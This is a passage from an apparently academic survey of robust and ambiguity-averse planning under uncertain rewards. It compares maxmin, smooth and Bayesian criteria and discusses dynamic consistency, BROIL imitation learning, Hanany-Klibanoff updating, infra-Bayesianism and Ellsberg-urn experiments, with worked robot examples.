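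Gradient steps also work for coupled sets of other shapes. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show that gradient steps reach a nearly optimal policy when the transition probabilities are known and every state has some chance of being the start. They also correct earlier papers that claimed the same for uncertain transitions. In their counterexample, with only two candidate transition models, the method stays near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy has a cost of 0.1.

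For large problems, Gadot and colleagues train neural networks to estimate the values and the occupancy measure. They test this on two simulated control tasks, a car that must climb out of a valley and a four-legged walking robot. They add a penalty to the reward in some range of actions or positions, train with one range and test with others, using 10 random seeds. When the test range is far from the training range, their agent collects more reward than an ordinary agent. It also collects more than an agent trained on many randomly varied penalties, even though it saw no such variations in training.

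Their agent also outperforms the ordinary one when the reward does not change. They cite earlier findings that this kind of penalty can improve average performance, so some of the advantage may come from better training in general. The experiment is therefore only moderate evidence for the guarantee. In small tabular problems, their coupled set also gives better results in the worst 5% of cases than a rectangular set.

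### Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning

The best-known use of the linear program with a posterior over rewards is BROIL, the name Brown and colleagues give to their method of maximising a blend of average return and conditional value at risk. The conditional value at risk looks awkward to optimise, because which hypotheses belong to the worst share depends on the policy. A threshold σ solves the problem. Write β for the share of the posterior in the tail, and u_i for the amount by which the return under hypothesis i falls short of σ:

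maximise σ − (1/β) Σ p_i u_i
subject to u_i ≥ σ − Σ d(s,a) r_i(s,a) and u_i ≥ 0 for every hypothesis i,
and the flow constraint for every state

For always mowing in the garden, with β = 0.8, the best threshold is 8. The shortfall is 0 under hypothesis 1 and 8 under hypothesis 2, so the value is 8 − (0.5 × 8)/0.8 = 3, the same as before. Adding λ times the average return keeps the program linear. Brown and colleagues note that other convex risk measures also work, such as entropic risk, which is the certainty equivalent under an exponential φ. The program is then convex instead of linear.

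They also offer a version that measures the agent against the demonstrator by subtracting the demonstrator's return under each hypothesis from the agent's. The demonstrator's returns are constants, so they shift the constraints without changing the program's structure, much as running totals do in the corridor.

In the main imitation test, an agent must cross a small grid of white and red cells to reach an exit, without knowing the penalty for either colour. The single demonstration keeps to white cells and does not cover the top right corner. The agent draws 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and guards against the worst 5%. The plan that maximises average return takes a short cut through red cells. The most cautious plan also takes a short cut, through one red cell, because white cells may carry a high penalty too and a longer route crosses more of them. When return is measured relative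 to the demonstrator's, the most cautious plan avoids red altogether. Whether caution about an unknown reward leads an agent to avoid the unfamiliar therefore depends on what the designer compares the agent with.

They compare both versions with two earlier methods. One plans for the worst reward function without using the posterior, and the other matches the demonstrator's behaviour on average while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. Both earlier methods produce erratic policies that do not always leave the grid quickly, and BROIL does clearly better. The comparison favours BROIL, though, because they score every method on the posterior that BROIL optimises. They do this to avoid choosing one reward function as the truth, but the results do not show how much BROIL helps when the posterior is wrong.

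The program took an average of 119 seconds on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 states, not counting the time to compute the posterior. Brown and colleagues compare this with about two hours, on a grid of similar size, for an earlier method that guards against unlucky outcomes when the reward is known.

The linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. The agent runs its current policy and scores the same trajectories under each of the N sampled reward functions, giving N estimated returns. The best threshold σ is always one of these returns, so the agent can try them all. It then improves the policy with a standard policy-gradient step in which only reward functions with returns at or below σ count towards the tail. Scoring takes more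 computation but no extra experience in the environment, which is usually the scarcer resource.

Javed and colleagues report that their method ranges from bold to cautious depending on its settings, and that it outperforms leading imitation methods when the demonstrations are ambiguous. They attribute the improvement to hedging across reward functions, whereas the other methods commit to one.

### Interruptions, retraining and built-in replanning

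Few real agents run one fixed policy from beginning to end. Operators interrupt them, developers retrain them, and many planners recompute at every step by design because their model of the world is never exact. When a program takes only two minutes, people are also tempted to rerun it from the agent's current state, which brings back the reversal in the coin example. A remedy that forbids replanning would be of little use to such agents.

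The designer can solve the coupled problem once and save the weights w of the least favourable mixture with the plan. From then on, the planner treats Σ w_i r_i as the true reward function. It can replan at every step with the ordinary Bellman recursion, and it will always choose the saved plan again as long as it breaks ties in that plan's favour.

Retraining causes no reversal either if it uses the original start distribution, because it then solves the original problem. Training on episodes that begin partway through can cause one. If a developer collects data from robots in room A and fine-tunes a maxmin policy on episodes that start there, the robots will learn to play safe. She may not think of this as replanning, but it has the same effect.

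An interruption can leave the agent in a state that the first plan never reaches, where the occupancy is zero and the program therefore gives no action. Grand-Clément points out that, in general, a policy can be optimal from a given start and still be bad in states it never reaches. An ordinary planner can use the stored mixture to find a best action in any state. But the mixture was least favourable for the original task, so the resulting action may have a poor worst case in the new state. A designer who expects interruptions does better to include them in the transition probabilities, so that the first plan accounts for them.

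Stored weights are least reliable when the task changes. Suppose the robot is in room A with a weight of 0.5 when its owner raises the safe reward there to 0.55 under both hypotheses. Under the stored weight, acting boldly is still worth 0.5, so the robot switches to the safe action. Judged from the start, acting safely in A and boldly in B earns 0.275 under hypothesis 1, while acting boldly in both rooms still guarantees 0.5, so the robot should have kept to its plan. A weight of 0.58 would have kept it acting boldly, and before the change that weight was just as good a choice as 0.5.

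The note about room B gives the right result here because it records that the robot already gets 0.5 under hypothesis 2. Acting boldly then brings the total to 0.5 under both hypotheses, while playing safe brings it to 0.275 under hypothesis 1 and 0.775 under hypothesis 2. A robot that expects its task to change should therefore store what the rest of the plan contributes under each hypothesis and compute new weights from that.

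## Replanning with a different update rule, or around one's own later choices

A robot that stores what the rest of its plan contributes, and uses those numbers when it chooses, has changed its update rule. The designer can then keep the coupled set and still have the robot solve its problem afresh in every state. But the robot gives up consequentialism, because its choices depend on more than what can still happen. A robot that keeps consequentialism can instead expect its preferences to change and plan around the change.

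### Beliefs that keep the plan in place

In the coin example, the robot still departs from its plan if it updates every prior by Bayes' rule. The same happens under the maximum likelihood rule, which first discards every prior except those that gave the observed event its highest probability. Both hypotheses give room A a probability of ½, so under either rule the robot keeps all its priors over the hypotheses unchanged, including the one under which acting boldly earns 0.

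Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, work in the other direction. They start from the plan the agent chose and the options it had, and ask which updated beliefs would leave the plan optimal. Their rules still use Bayes' rule, but only on some of the priors. To build such a set of beliefs, the agent

1. lists the alternatives that differ from its plan only in the branch it has reached,
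2. finds the priors under which the plan is at least as good as all of these alternatives,
3. picks one of these priors and notes how much the plan is worth in this branch under it,
4. adds any other priors that value the plan at least as highly in this branch, keeping the set convex.

In the coin example, a prior is a weight w on hypothesis 1, combined with a fair coin. In room A, acting boldly is worth w and playing safe is worth 0.4, so the second step keeps the weights from 0.4 to 1. If the robot picks 0.4 in the third step, it cannot add any weights below 0.4, and its updated set runs from 0.4 to 1. In room B the hypotheses swap roles, and the robot keeps the weights from 0 to 0.6. Narrower ranges work too. The weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are kept in both rooms, and these are the least favourable weights from before the toss. A robot that fixes one of them at the start is therefore using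 the smallest update of this kind.

With the widest range, the worst case for acting boldly in A is exactly 0.4, the same as playing safe, so the robot is willing to continue with its plan but doesn't strictly prefer to. Starting the range at 0.5 breaks the tie, but Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule of this kind can always break such ties. In their example, the best plan is an even mixture of two bets, which guarantees 4/3, while either bet alone guarantees 5/4. After the message, every update that keeps the plan makes the mixture worth exactly as much as one of the two bets, so the agent no longer strictly prefers its plan.

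They also prove that a suitable update always exists for a maxmin agent if every prior gives the observed event a positive probability and the agent can randomise over its options. But the updated set no longer describes what the robot has learned. Someone who read the range from 0.4 to 1 as knowledge would wrongly conclude that seeing room A was evidence against hypothesis 2. Hanany and Klibanoff say that one may view consistency as a form of rationalisation, in which the updated beliefs support a choice already made.

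### Why the update depends on the options

Their version of Ellsberg's urn shows how the updated beliefs vary with the problem. In the colours used above, the chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of blue is between 1/4 and 5/12. If the agent learns that the ball is not green and updates every prior, the chance of red is between 4/9 and 4/7. It then prefers betting on red to betting on blue, whether or not green also pays, although at the start it preferred a bet on blue or green to a bet on red or green.

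To keep its plan, the agent must trim this range differently in the two problems. At first a single belief, a chance of exactly ½, would serve for both. Hanany and Klibanoff then add a hedge that pays 19/36 if the ball is red or blue, and the same as the other bets if it is green. The hedge does not change the best plan in either problem, but it does change which beliefs support that plan:

| Choice | First plan | Chance of red kept, without the hedge | Chance of red kept, with the hedge |
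|---|---|---|---|
| Red, or blue | Red | 1/2 to 4/7 | 19/36 to 4/7 |
| Red-or-green, or blue-or-green | Blue-or-green | 4/9 to 1/2 | 4/9 to 17/36 |

With the hedge, the two ranges no longer overlap, so no single set of updated beliefs keeps both plans.

To stay consistent, the robot's update rule must also depend on the available options, not just the plan. Suppose room A offers a reckless action in place of the safe one, and it earns 3 under hypothesis 1 and −1 under hypothesis 2. Being bold in both rooms is still the best first plan, since being reckless in A and bold in B guarantees only 0. But if the robot enters A with weights from 0.4 to 1, it values the reckless action at 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 = 0.6 and the bold one at 0.4, so it drops its plan. It keeps the plan only if its lowest weight on hypothesis 1 is at most 1/3, whereas that weight had to be at least 0.4 when the safe action was available.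 Hanany and Klibanoff prove in general that, for maxmin agents, no consistent rule of this kind can ignore the set of options, even when the plan stays the same.

The update need not depend on any option that another option beats in the reached branch. If several plans are tied for best, it also need not depend on which one the agent chose. When the set of priors is rectangular, the largest consistent update is the same as updating every prior in the ordinary way, so the special rule changes nothing in these problems, where it is not needed.

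A larger drawback for a planner is that it has to know the first plan before it can update, so it still has to solve the coupled problem at the start. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, give algorithms for the update itself, which they describe as easy to implement. The guarantee also covers only the options in the original problem. If the owner raises the safe reward in A to 0.55, a robot with the widest range switches to it, although the first plan would still be best when judged from the start.

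### Reweighting for a smooth agent

Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extend the approach to other kinds of ambiguity aversion, including the smooth criterion. A smooth agent has weights on its hypotheses instead of a set of priors, so it changes the weights. Where the hypotheses agree about the chance of reaching a branch, as they do under reward uncertainty, the rule is:

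new weight on hypothesis i ∝ p_i · φ′(return from the start) / φ′(return in this branch)

Both returns are for the first plan under hypothesis i, and φ′ is the slope of φ. If the chance of reaching the branch differs between hypotheses, the rule also multiplies by its value under hypothesis i, as Bayes' rule does.

In the coin example with even odds and φ(x) = −exp(−2x), the bold plan, evaluated from the start, returns 0.5 under both hypotheses. In room A it returns 1 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, so the updated weights on the hypotheses are 0.88 and 0.12. With these weights, acting boldly has a certainty equivalent of 0.72, against 0.40 for playing safe, so the robot keeps to its plan.

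When the agent considers a small change of action in the room, hypothesis i counts in proportion to its weight times φ′ at the return the agent now expects under i. The rule divides the weight by this slope, which cancels it, and multiplies by the slope from the start. The robot in room A therefore trades off the hypotheses exactly as it did before the toss, with one half each.

Hanany and Klibanoff show that this is the only consistent rule among a large class of reweightings of Bayes' rule. Its result also doesn't depend on the order in which news arrives. In their urn example, with two equally likely scenarios for the number of blue balls, Bayes' rule gives the scenario with fewer blue balls a weight of 0.42 after the message "not green". Their rule gives it 0.46 if the agent planned to bet on red and 0.38 if it planned to bet on blue-or-green. Relative to Bayes' rule, the weights shift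 towards the scenario in which the planned bet does better after the message, as they do in room A.

### A consistent choice or a consistent ranking

These rules guarantee only that the planned action remains optimal. Epstein and Schneider's axiom applies to every pair of plans, including plans the agent would never choose. Grünwald and Halpern call a problem "time consistent" if the same decisions are optimal before and after the observation, and reserve "dynamic consistency" for the condition on the whole ranking of plans.

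A robot's choices can be consistent even if its ranking of the options is inconsistent. Suppose the safe action in the coin example earns 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the robot can also idle for a reward of 0.1. It plans to play safe in both rooms and does so. But before the toss it values being bold in both rooms at 0.5 and idling at 0.1, while in either room it ranks idling above acting boldly. This reversal doesn't affect its choice because it rejects both of those options.

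Grünwald and Halpern prove that, when the agent updates every prior in a given set, all problems based on that set have consistent rankings if and only if, in all of them, each decision that is optimal after the observation was also optimal before it. A designer with one task in mind can check whether that task's plan stays optimal after the observation and ignore the rest of the ranking. If she means to reuse the set of hypotheses in tasks she has not yet thought of, she cannot guarantee consistent plans without also guaranteeing consistent rankings.

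Hanany and Klibanoff show that their kind of update cannot preserve the whole ranking, even among plans that differ only within the reached branch. In one example, the only update that keeps the plan gives red a probability of 4/7. Two rejected options that the agent valued at 2.5 each at the start are then worth 3.86 and 3.57. The change in ranking matters if the planned action becomes unavailable and the robot must take its second choice.

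### Storing the unreached branches

The obstacle comes from requiring the updated agent to be an ordinary maxmin agent again, with probabilities only for what can still happen. Without this requirement, a simple rule preserves the ranking. Hanany and Klibanoff attribute it to Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. To compare two options in room A, the agent fills in what its plan would have earned in room B and applies the original criterion to the whole plan. Plans that agree outside room A then keep their order by definition. Hanany and Klibanoff set the rule aside because the agent's updated preferences are generally of a different kind from its original ones.

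Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in a 2020 series of posts, avoids that problem by widening the definition of a belief to a set of pairs. Each pair has a measure m, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and a constant b. A plan's value is its expected reward under m plus b, minimized over the pairs. When the agent enters a branch, it keeps the part of each m that lies in that branch and adds to the matching b what its plan would have earned elsewhere under m. The result is another set of pairs, so the agent can update again in the same way.

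This makes the note about room B part of the belief. Its entries, 0 under hypothesis 1 and 0.5 under hypothesis 2, become the constants, so acting boldly again scores 0.5, playing safe scores 0.2, and the agent sticks to its plan. Kosoy and Appel then shift and rescale the scores so that a sure reward of 0 is worth 0 and a sure reward of 1 is worth 1. Here that doubles the scores to 1 and 0.4, which does not change the ranking.

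The stored constants depend on the plan's rewards elsewhere but not on the options in the room, so the robot handles the reckless action and the raised safe reward correctly without a new update. It needs one constant per hypothesis, which it can compute from the first plan's expected returns in each state.

However, the constant for room B assumes that the robot would have carried out its plan there. Suppose the plan had been to play safe in both rooms, so that room B contributes 0.2 under each hypothesis. Acting boldly in A would then bring the total to 0.7 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other, while playing safe would bring it to 0.4 under both, so the robot would play safe. With this update, the robot keeps to its plan whether that plan guarantees 0.4 or 0.5, so it still has to find the better one before it sets out.

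A cruder device, which needs no constants, is Truman Bewley's principle of inertia, by which an agent abandons its plan only for something it prefers. Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, study traders who prefer one option to another only if it is better under every prior. For such agents, updating every prior is the only rule that guarantees dynamic consistency, the opposite of the result for maxmin agents. Their preferences leave many choices open, so Beissner and Zierhut add inertia. A robot in room A that follows this principle keeps acting boldly, because playing safe is worse under hypothesis 1. But inertia would also preserve the plan of being bold in A and safe in B, which guarantees only 0.2. Beissner and Zierhut call the principle controversial and note that critics may object that it lacks an axiomatic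 foundation.

### Planning around later choices

An agent that cares only about what can still happen cannot avoid changing preferences, but it can anticipate them. It predicts what it will want later and treats those future choices as constraints on its present plan. Economists call this consistent planning or sophistication, and the idea goes back to Robert Strotz in the 1950s. Marciano Siniscalchi's *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2011) gives it a foundation for ambiguity-averse agents, in terms of preferences over whole decision trees.

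In a task with a fixed number of steps, the agent works backwards and records the value of each state under each hypothesis separately:

u_i(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) u_i(s′) ]

In each state, the planner chooses the probabilities π(a|s) that maximize the lowest of the values u_i(s), taking its later choices as given. This recursion keeps a separate value for each hypothesis, so it preserves which one gave the worst case. The robust Bellman recursion loses that information because it keeps only one number per state.

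In the coin example, the consistent planner foresees that it will play safe in either room. Each room is worth 0.4 under both hypotheses, and so is the whole task. It therefore accepts 0.45 to skip the toss, as does the robot that plans with the hull. The two robots differ if they can only act boldly. The rooms are then worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) under the two hypotheses. Averaging over the toss gives 0.5 under each hypothesis, so the consistent planner values the task at 0.5. The robot that plans with the hull values it at 0 and would accept 0.01 to avoid a toss that earns 0.5 in expectation whichever hypothesis is true.

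The two robots also value commitment differently. Suppose the designer offers a lock that forces the robot to be bold in whichever room it enters. The lock raises the consistent planner's guarantee from 0.4 to 0.5, so that robot would give up as much as 0.1 in reward for it. The robot that uses the hull values the locked plan at 0 and would refuse the lock even if it didn't have to give up any reward.

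In the corridor, the consistent planner foresees that it would play safe in room B, so acting boldly in room A could leave it with only 0.4. It therefore plays safe in both rooms, which guarantees 0.8. The first plan guarantees 1, so the lock is worth 0.2 here.

Foresight therefore prevents the worst result of replanning but does not recover the first plan. The robot also still has a reason to avoid information, as it does when planning with the hull. Hanany and Klibanoff treat this as a drawback of inconsistent preferences, since dynamic consistency serves partly to ensure that information never has negative value.

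For software, the lock may carry no penalty, in which case the consistent planner chooses it and carries out the first plan. Consistent planning is most useful when the designer cannot bind the later decision maker. If she expects operators to rerun the planner in room A, she can include their choice in her calculation, even though she would have chosen differently.

Hanany and Klibanoff describe other ways to manage the conflict between earlier and later preferences. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treat the agent at different times as players in a game and look for an equilibrium. Jean-Yves Jaffray looks for a compromise plan that is not too bad by the preferences of any stage and that no other plan beats at every stage. Edward McClennen's resolute agent does what it planned, even against its present inclination. Hanany and Klibanoff present their own updates as a way to be resolute without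 acting against one's preferences, since the preferences change to suit the plan.

### Whether unreached branches should matter

Suppose a coin flip sent one robot to room A, while another was always going to start there. With stored constants, the first acts boldly and the second cautiously, although they have the same options and know equally little about the reward. A consequentialist objects that this difference can't be justified by anything either robot can still affect, since the first robot will never get any reward from room B.

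Hanany and Klibanoff report Machina's reply that an agent that departs from expected utility does not value each branch separately. The good outcome in room B helped make a bold choice in room A acceptable, so ignoring room B after the toss replaces the agent's preferences with different ones. Hanany and Klibanoff add in their later paper that consistent updating gives the agent at least as much value, judged from the start, as any other way of updating. An agent that had to choose its update rule in advance would therefore choose a consistent one.

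This does not settle the matter for someone already in room A, because both replies depend on judging the choice from before the toss. The consequentialist can answer that the earlier point of view should no longer govern the choice. It is hard to say which of two moments in one person's life should prevail. The case is clearer for a robot's designer, because she chooses the rule before the toss and bears the average result.

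The objection has more force where the designer's model may be wrong, because the case for caring about unreached branches depends on the model being right that they could have happened. Suppose the coin is rigged and always sends the robot to room A. If hypothesis 2 is true, acting boldly then earns 0, with no chance of earning 1 in room B to make up for it, while playing safe would have earned 0.4. The robot cannot tell from a single visit to room A that room B was never possible. A consequentialist robot avoids this error because it considers only the rewards in the room it is in.

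### What people do in the laboratory

*A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009), the working paper behind a 2012 article, tested which principle ambiguity-averse people give up. The experiment had 90 participants, nearly all students, in four sessions in Mannheim. The urn held 10 yellow balls and 20 blue or green balls in an unknown mix, and each winning bet paid €4. Participants made the two standard Ellsberg choices, then the same two choices for the case in which the ball was not green. The experimenters dropped six people who reported no confidence in at least one of their choices, because they might have been indifferent.

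Of the remaining 84, 55% were ambiguity averse, 38% neutral and 7% ambiguity loving. Their choices after the news divided as follows:

| Choices satisfied | Averse | Neutral | Loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both principles | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Consequentialism only | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| Dynamic consistency only | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Overall, 77% were consequentialist and 32% dynamically consistent. Random answers would more often be consequentialist, since half of all possible answers after the news satisfy consequentialism and only a quarter satisfy dynamic consistency. But chance does not explain the pattern. Among the 52 people who were not ambiguity-neutral, 79% were consequentialist, well above the 50% expected by chance, and 12% were dynamically consistent, significantly below 25%. When Dominiak and colleagues classified the ambiguity-averse participants by update rule, 83% fitted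 the rule that updates every prior and 17% fitted maximum likelihood.

These participants only had to imagine the news, but *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with real news and a task very close to the coin example. A bag held 200 cards, half odd and half even. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in an unknown mix that was the same for both halves. In each session in Rotterdam, a recruit who did not bet drew a card and kept it hidden. The 157 participants who bet then chose a colour for odd cards and a colour for even cards, with a prize of €10.

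Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even cards wins with probability 67/200 whatever the mix, because fewer blue cards means more yellow ones. Betting on red for both wins with probability 66/200. The first bet is a hedge that corresponds to being bold in both rooms, and red corresponds to the safe action. The recruit who had drawn the card then revealed whether it was odd or even, which gives no information about the mix, and the participants chose again. They could no longer hedge, and only red had known odds.

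About a third of the participants were ambiguity averse, and most of these followed consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency. 42% were ambiguity neutral, and around two thirds of them satisfied both principles. Across the sample, 73% satisfied consequentialism, and violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of consequentialism. The measured share of averse people may be slightly too low, because the cautious choice lowered expected winnings by about 5 cents, which very mildly averse people might not have accepted.

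The test has two weak points. Each person saw only one signal, so Bleichrodt and colleagues had to assume that person would have chosen the same way after the other. Choices after "odd" and "even" did not differ significantly, which supports the assumption. The researchers also measured consequentialism by comparing the final choice with an earlier bet on a different bag, whose mix another recruit had chosen. Someone with different beliefs about the two bags could appear to violate consequentialism while still ignoring what might have happened.

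Both experiments suggest that most ambiguity-averse people behave like the replanning robot when their hedge disappears. Neither let participants pay for a binding choice, so it is unclear how many foresaw the reversal.

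## Planning for expected reward instead

A designer can get both consequentialism and dynamic consistency by giving up ambiguity aversion. The agent then maximises expected reward, as Bayesian decision theory recommends.

### Why an expected-reward planner keeps its plan

By the law of iterated expectations, an overall average equals the average of the averages in each branch, weighted by how likely each branch is. The value of a plan therefore splits up:

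expected return = Σ_B P(B) · (expected return in branch B), summed over the branches

Suppose the agent reaches branch B and finds a continuation whose expected return is g higher than that of the one it planned. Including that continuation in the original plan would have raised the plan's expected return by P(B) · g, because the change affects no other branch. But the original plan was already optimal, so no such continuation exists. The agent can also ignore unreached branches, just as it can ignore past rewards.

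This reasoning fails for a maxmin agent because the minimum of a sum can exceed the sum of the minimums, as it does for the bold plan in the coin example.

The averages inside a branch must use the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after the agent reaches it. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and never observes a reward, every hypothesis makes the branch equally likely, so the probabilities p_i don't change. The agent can therefore use the same mean reward function in every state, with the ordinary Bellman recursion:

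r̄(s,a) = Σ p_i r_i(s,a)

If the robot gives the two hypotheses equal weight in the coin example, acting boldly has a mean reward of 0.5 in either room. The robot therefore acts boldly wherever it lands and earns 0.5 in expectation under both hypotheses, the same amount the first maxmin plan guarantees. It turns down an offer of 0.45 to skip the toss, and it has no reason to switch off its camera or give up reward for a lock.

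The match with maxmin depends on the weights. If the robot gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.7, acting boldly is worth 0.7 in room A and 0.3 in room B. It plans to be bold in A and safe in B, and it is consistent because it follows that plan. The plan returns 0.55 on average but only 0.2 if hypothesis 2 is true, so the robot has no protection against being wrong about the reward.

Consistency also saves work, because a Bayesian who waits and solves only the branch that occurs takes the same actions as one who writes out a complete plan in advance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) point out in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that waiting may be exponentially simpler in a problem with many branches.

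### The case against ambiguity aversion

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, published with several replies in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2009, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that economists should stop treating ambiguity aversion as rational. They use a test of rationality from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who proposed the maxmin criterion. A choice is rational if the person who made it does not regret it after seeing the decision analysed, without receiving any new information. Ellsberg's choices may pass this test when there is only one bet to make. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add a second stage and argue that every way of handling it leads to behaviour that should embarrass the agent.

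They first consider an agent that sticks to its plan. In the colours used above, the chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The agent can pay an amount S to receive 10 if the ball is green. It then learns whether the ball is green, and if it isn't, it bets on red or on blue for a prize of 10. When S is 3, the worst-case values are:

| Plan | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Don't pay, then bet on red | 3.33 |
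| Don't pay, then bet on blue | 0 |
| Pay 3, then bet on red | 0.33 |
| Pay 3, then bet on blue | 3.67 |

The agent pays and then bets on blue. If S is above 3.33, it doesn't pay, and it bets on red. Once it knows the ball is not green, the two situations differ only in a cost it can't recover, which is the same for both bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the agent lets a sunk cost decide its bet, which economics teachers train their students not to do.

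The label is somewhat unfair. Siniscalchi observes in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the agent's bet in each situation would be the same if S were zero and it started there. The cost only determines which plan is best at the start. The bets differ because one agent would have received 10 for green and the other nothing, so this is another case of an unreached branch affecting a choice.

An agent that replans without foreseeing its change of mind does worse. Suppose it can bet on red-or-green for free, or pay a small fee to hear whether the ball is green and then choose between red and blue if it is not. A green ball pays out in either case. The agent pays the fee because it plans to choose blue, which would give it the bet on blue-or-green. After hearing "not green" it switches to red, so whatever the colour of the ball, it gets what the free bet would have given it, minus the fee.

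An agent that foresees the switch will prefer not to hear the message. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare such an agent to a statistician who refuses to look at data. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away her cigarettes, because she can't reason away a craving. But an ambiguity model is only a way of thinking about uncertainty, and someone who dislikes its results can change the model.

They also reject Hanany and Klibanoff's updates. After "not green", the agent that paid must put the chance of blue between 1/3 and 2/3, while the agent that didn't pay puts it between 0 and 2/3, even though both have learned the same thing. They consider the rule circular as well, because beliefs are supposed to determine the best choice, but this rule derives beliefs from a choice already made.

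Finally, they object that Epstein and Schneider avoid reversals by leaving out the messages that cause them. They argue that a theory of rational choice should prescribe a choice after "not green", which is an ordinary piece of news. This is their weakest objection, at least for a designer who uses the rectangular hull, because the hull determines a choice after every message. She can still object to the choice itself, which is worth 0.4 instead of 0.5 in the coin example.

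These objections rest on Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and that choices based on the updated beliefs should agree with the earlier plan. Unlike a Bayesian agent, an agent with Ellsberg's preferences cannot have beliefs that meet both requirements.

Proponents of planning for expected reward think the choices people make in Ellsberg's problem come from a good habit used in the wrong place. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, so it makes sense to be wary. But the contents of a laboratory urn don't depend on the bet. Likewise, the designer's wishes don't depend on what the robot plans to do. On this account, a maxmin robot treats the designer's unknown wishes as if an opponent had chosen them.

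### The steps that the replies reject

Siniscalchi accepts much of the critique. He agrees that an agent that fails to foresee its own reversals isn't rational, and he shares the doubts about letting unreached branches affect a choice. He traces the conflict between consequentialism and dynamic consistency to Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on outcomes they share. Together with Savage's way of updating, this principle is equivalent to consequentialism and dynamic consistency combined. Ellsberg's choices violate the principle.

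He rejects the charge of information aversion. An agent that declines to hear the message also gains the ability to carry out its plan, so its choice doesn't show that it dislikes information itself. Similarly, preferring an even chance of 10 or 0 to a sure 2 doesn't show a taste for risk, because the gamble also has a higher expected value. To isolate the agent's attitude to information, one would have to let it commit to a full plan whether or not it hears the message. Information would then never be harmful, because the agent could always plan to ignore it.

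Siniscalchi also denies that dynamic inconsistency must embarrass the agent. If a person has thought about her inconsistent preferences and still holds them, he sees no higher standard of rationality that condemns her, and he thinks her critics are expressing their own taste. This is a reasonable defence of a person, but it helps a robot's designer less, because the robot has no preferences until the designer chooses a criterion for it. The designer can look at the reversals a criterion produces and pick a different criterion.

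Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that coherent choices are not enough to make a Bayesian rational, because her beliefs also need justification. They describe a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents some deaths and causes others, and nobody knows the probabilities. She could pick numbers arbitrarily and maximise expected benefit, but she could not defend the numbers to bereaved parents. When justification and coherence conflict, they say, there may be no perfectly rational choice, and maxmin is one acceptable compromise.

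In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how an agent should form them. This matters a great deal for an agent that has to assign probabilities to reward hypotheses, because it may have almost nothing to base them on.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics that nobody has shown ambiguity aversion to be a rational response to ambiguity. He denies that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options. If one option is better under some reasonable priors and worse under others, the agent may suspend judgement. It still has to choose, and Nehring argues that the probabilities that best support its choice can depend on the other options available.

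### What the mean reward leaves out

The mean reward function does not reflect how much the hypotheses disagree. Suppose a robot must reach a goal and receives a reward of −0.1 per step. The direct route takes four steps, two of them across a type of terrain the designer never considered. The detour takes eight steps on familiar ground. The unknown terrain has a weight of +1 or −1 per cell, with equal probability.

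| Route | Weight +1 | Weight −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across | 1.6 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| Around | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The mean weight is 0, so the robot treats the terrain as if it were known to be harmless and takes the shorter path across it. With weights of +100 and −100, the average return from crossing would still be −0.4, and the robot would risk losing 200 to save four steps. A maxmin robot goes around in both cases.

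Inverse reward design doesn't correct this. If the terrain was absent from the environment the designer had in mind, her reward function gives no evidence about its weight, so the posterior for the weight is the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested planners in gridworlds with this kind of unforeseen terrain.

The result depends on the symmetry of the prior. If q is the probability that the weight is −1, crossing has an average return of 1.6 − 4q, so the robot goes around when q is above 0.6. With weights of ±100, it goes around when q is above 0.501. If the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit, say −10 against +1, the robot goes around even when the two are equally likely, because crossing then averages −9.4. A prior that favors the positive weight has worse effects. With weights of ±1 and q below 0.45, the average reward for a cell of unknown terrain exceeds the step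 penalty, so the robot will stay on the terrain for as long as the task allows.

A Bayesian can fairly reply that the symmetric prior was a bad one. If a designer thinks that things she forgot to mention are more often harmful than valuable, her prior should reflect that. But she may have no basis for choosing a particular probability. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with two invented words. They ask for the probability that all "cydophines" are "abordites". An even chance seems neutral, and so does an equal chance for each of four ways the two classes might be related, but the two answers conflict. The robot's prior has the same problem. If the designer gives equal probability to lava, quicksand and a flower bed, the terrain is harmful with probability 2/3 and the robot goes around. If she gives equal probability to "harmful" and "valuable", the probability of harm is 1/2 and the robot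 crosses.

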